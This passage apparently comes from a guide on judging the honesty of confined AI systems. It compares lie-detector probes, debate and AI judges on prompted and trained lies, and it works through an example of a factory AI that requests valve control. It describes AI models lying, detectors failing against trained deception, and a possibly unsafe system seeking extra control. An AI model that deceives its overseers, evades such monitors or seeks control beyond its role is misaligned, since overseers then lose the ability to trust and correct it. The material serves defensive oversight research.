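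| Detector | How it works | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Reads internal activity while the model answers | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Asks the model whether it lied, and reads internal activity as it says yes or no | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Asks 50 unrelated questions and measures how strongly the model leans towards yes or no | 0.85 | 0.50 |

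All three detectors did much worse on trained lies, which are closer to what a captor fears. A separate AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the same lies. That score is inflated because the researchers had discarded the trained models' responses if the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. None of the models had been trained to evade the detectors, and such training would probably make their lies harder to catch.

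In tests on 31 models of very different sizes, the detectors worked better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Cooney and colleagues took this as a reason to continue the research, but concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They thought detectors could more plausibly contribute to a wider audit.

Small technical errors can also greatly change how much evidence of honesty a pass seems to provide. An earlier paper had reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold for an alarm, and with the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73%. The correction lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass from about 25 to 3.7.

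In-game messages are also harder to judge, because a character may say something that is false in reality but true in the story, or the model may adopt the character's belief while playing the part. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and reports failures. Captors should be wary of using a detector on in-game messages if its makers tested it only on ordinary questions.

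The table below gives the results for these methods as likelihood ratios, which makes them easier to compare. It assumes that each method makes mistakes equally often on true and false claims. The debate figures come from questions about science, so they are only a rough guide to how much debate might help a captor judge honesty.

| Method | Correct judgements | Likelihood ratio of a favourable verdict | Independent favourable verdicts needed to reach 36 |
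|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe on trained lies | 52% | 1.08 | 45 |
| One person, unaided | 54% | 1.17 | 23 |
| One person after a debate | 58% | 1.36 | 12 |
| Did-You-Lie probe on trained lies | 65% | 1.86 | 6 |
| Weighted vote after a debate | 65% | 1.88 | 6 |
| AI judge reading the reasoning, on trained lies | 82% | 4.56 | 3 |

### Assessing one message

Suppose a confined system that monitors a factory reports that the bearing in pump 3 is worn and will fail within two days. It asks for control of the coolant valves so that it can redirect the flow, and says that it only wants to protect the plant. The captors think there is a 20% chance that the system is safe. They could assess the message as follows:

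1. **Divide the message into parts.** It contains two factual claims (the worn bearing and the two-day deadline), a request for the valves, and an assurance about the system's motives.
2. **Decide how sure to be before taking each action.** Inspecting the pump costs an hour and an unexpected failure would cost 20, so an inspection is worthwhile if the chance of a worn bearing is at least 5%. Handing over the valves is more like a release, so the captors require a 90% chance that the system is safe.
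3. **Check the facts by a route the system cannot influence.** An engineer opens the pump and finds that the bearing is worn. The captors can act on this without trusting the system.
4. **Look for what the message leaves out.** A colleague who has not read it consults the plant's manual and finds that staff can redirect the coolant by hand.
5. **Test any claim that nobody can check directly.** The captors give a separate copy the same sensor readings without the message, and it estimates that the bearing will last three weeks. They also give both copies old readings from a pump whose failure date they know. The second copy comes much closer.
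6. **Get an opposing argument if the answer still matters.** A different system argues for three weeks and the confined system argues for two days. Several engineers read the debate and vote separately, and most of them choose three weeks.
7. **Estimate what the evidence says about the system, counting related checks only once.** The worn bearing has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because an unsafe system that wanted the valves would also report a real fault. A Did-You-Lie probe finds nothing wrong, which is worth about 1.9. The captors think a safe system would be half as likely as an unsafe one to get the deadline so wrong, which is worth 0.5. They do not count the vote separately, since it concerns the same deadline. The combined ratio is about 0.93, which leaves the probability of safety at 19%.
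8. **Make each decision separately and record the reasons.** The engineers replace the bearing and redirect the coolant themselves, and the captors refuse to hand over the valves.
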